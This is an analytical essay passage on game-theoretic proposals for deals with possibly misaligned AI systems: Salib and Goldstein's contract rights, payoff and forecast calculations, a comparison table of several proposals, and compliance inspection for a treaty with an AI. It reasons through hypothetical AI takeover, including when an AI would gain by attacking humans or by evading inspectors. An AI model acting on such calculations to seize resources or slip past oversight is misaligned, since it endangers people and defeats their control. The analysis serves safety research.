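Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts would enforce many small contracts between people and AI systems. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Neither side would then want to destroy a valuable trading partner. Salib and Goldstein don't think a contract could directly prevent a war between people and AI, because the war might leave no court to enforce it.

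The model starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side gets 3,000 units if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each contract earns each side 3 units. After 1,667 contracts, each has earned 5,001, more than either could have gained by attacking at the start.

However, the model assumes that neither side discounts later gains. Salib and Goldstein state that discounting would generally only mean that more contracts were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each round has a probability s of being the last, the expected total from trading is 3/s, which exceeds 5,000 only if s is below 0.06%. If s is higher, attacking is more profitable no matter how many contracts are possible.

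Contracts also don't remove the need for a forecast. Salib and Goldstein note that mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. Let V be the total value of trade to each side, and let p be the probability that the other side will trade peacefully. Trading peacefully is better than attacking when

pV > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), or p > 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

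At 1,667 contracts, each side would need to be 99.9% sure that the other intends to trade. The figure falls to 50% at 2,000 contracts and 9% at 5,000. In this model, large gains from trade can therefore make up for a poor forecast. Legal rights could also help each side see that the other intends to trade.

Salib and Goldstein accept that none of this would restrain an arbitrarily powerful AI, but think that quite powerful ones would still prefer to trade. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect only 40% by fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave each more than 40%. But if the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, the AI could expect about 98% by fighting.

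An AI can also gain from trading with people when it is better than them at everything. Suppose an hour of A's computing is worth 1,000 units to A, and maintaining a server would take A six minutes. A would give up 100 units by doing the job itself, so it gains by paying a person anything less. This argument fails if the land and energy that keep the person alive would be worth more to A than the person's work. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this possibility, which accounts for much of their disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a superintelligence to find better uses for nearly everything people need.

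### What each approach has to predict

The proposals differ in how powerful an agent they could restrain, and most are meant to rely less on a forecast of the agent's decision.

| Source | Agent in view | Need for a forecast of its decision |
|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | An AI that will become a superintelligence | Essential to any deal, but beyond people's abilities |
| Redwood Research on early deals | An AI with at most about a 1% chance of gaining control | None for help that people can check before paying; some for a promise not to take over |
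| Nardo | A misaligned AI that couldn't overpower its opponents | Less, because people verify compliance before paying |
| Redwood Research on honesty | A misaligned AI that could benefit from a deal | None for the policy itself, which helps the AI to predict people |
| Salib and Goldstein | An AI that could threaten people but would find a war costly | None for each small contract; some to judge whether the AI will attack |

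For the treaty with A, inspectors could check the listed computers every month, and the human side could give A computing time each month if A had complied the month before. The human side would then need a forecast mainly for breaches that inspectors might miss or that would put A beyond their reach. If the computing time let A build up enough power for such a breach, L would grow each month, and the human side would need a higher probability of compliance to continue the treaty than it had needed to sign it.
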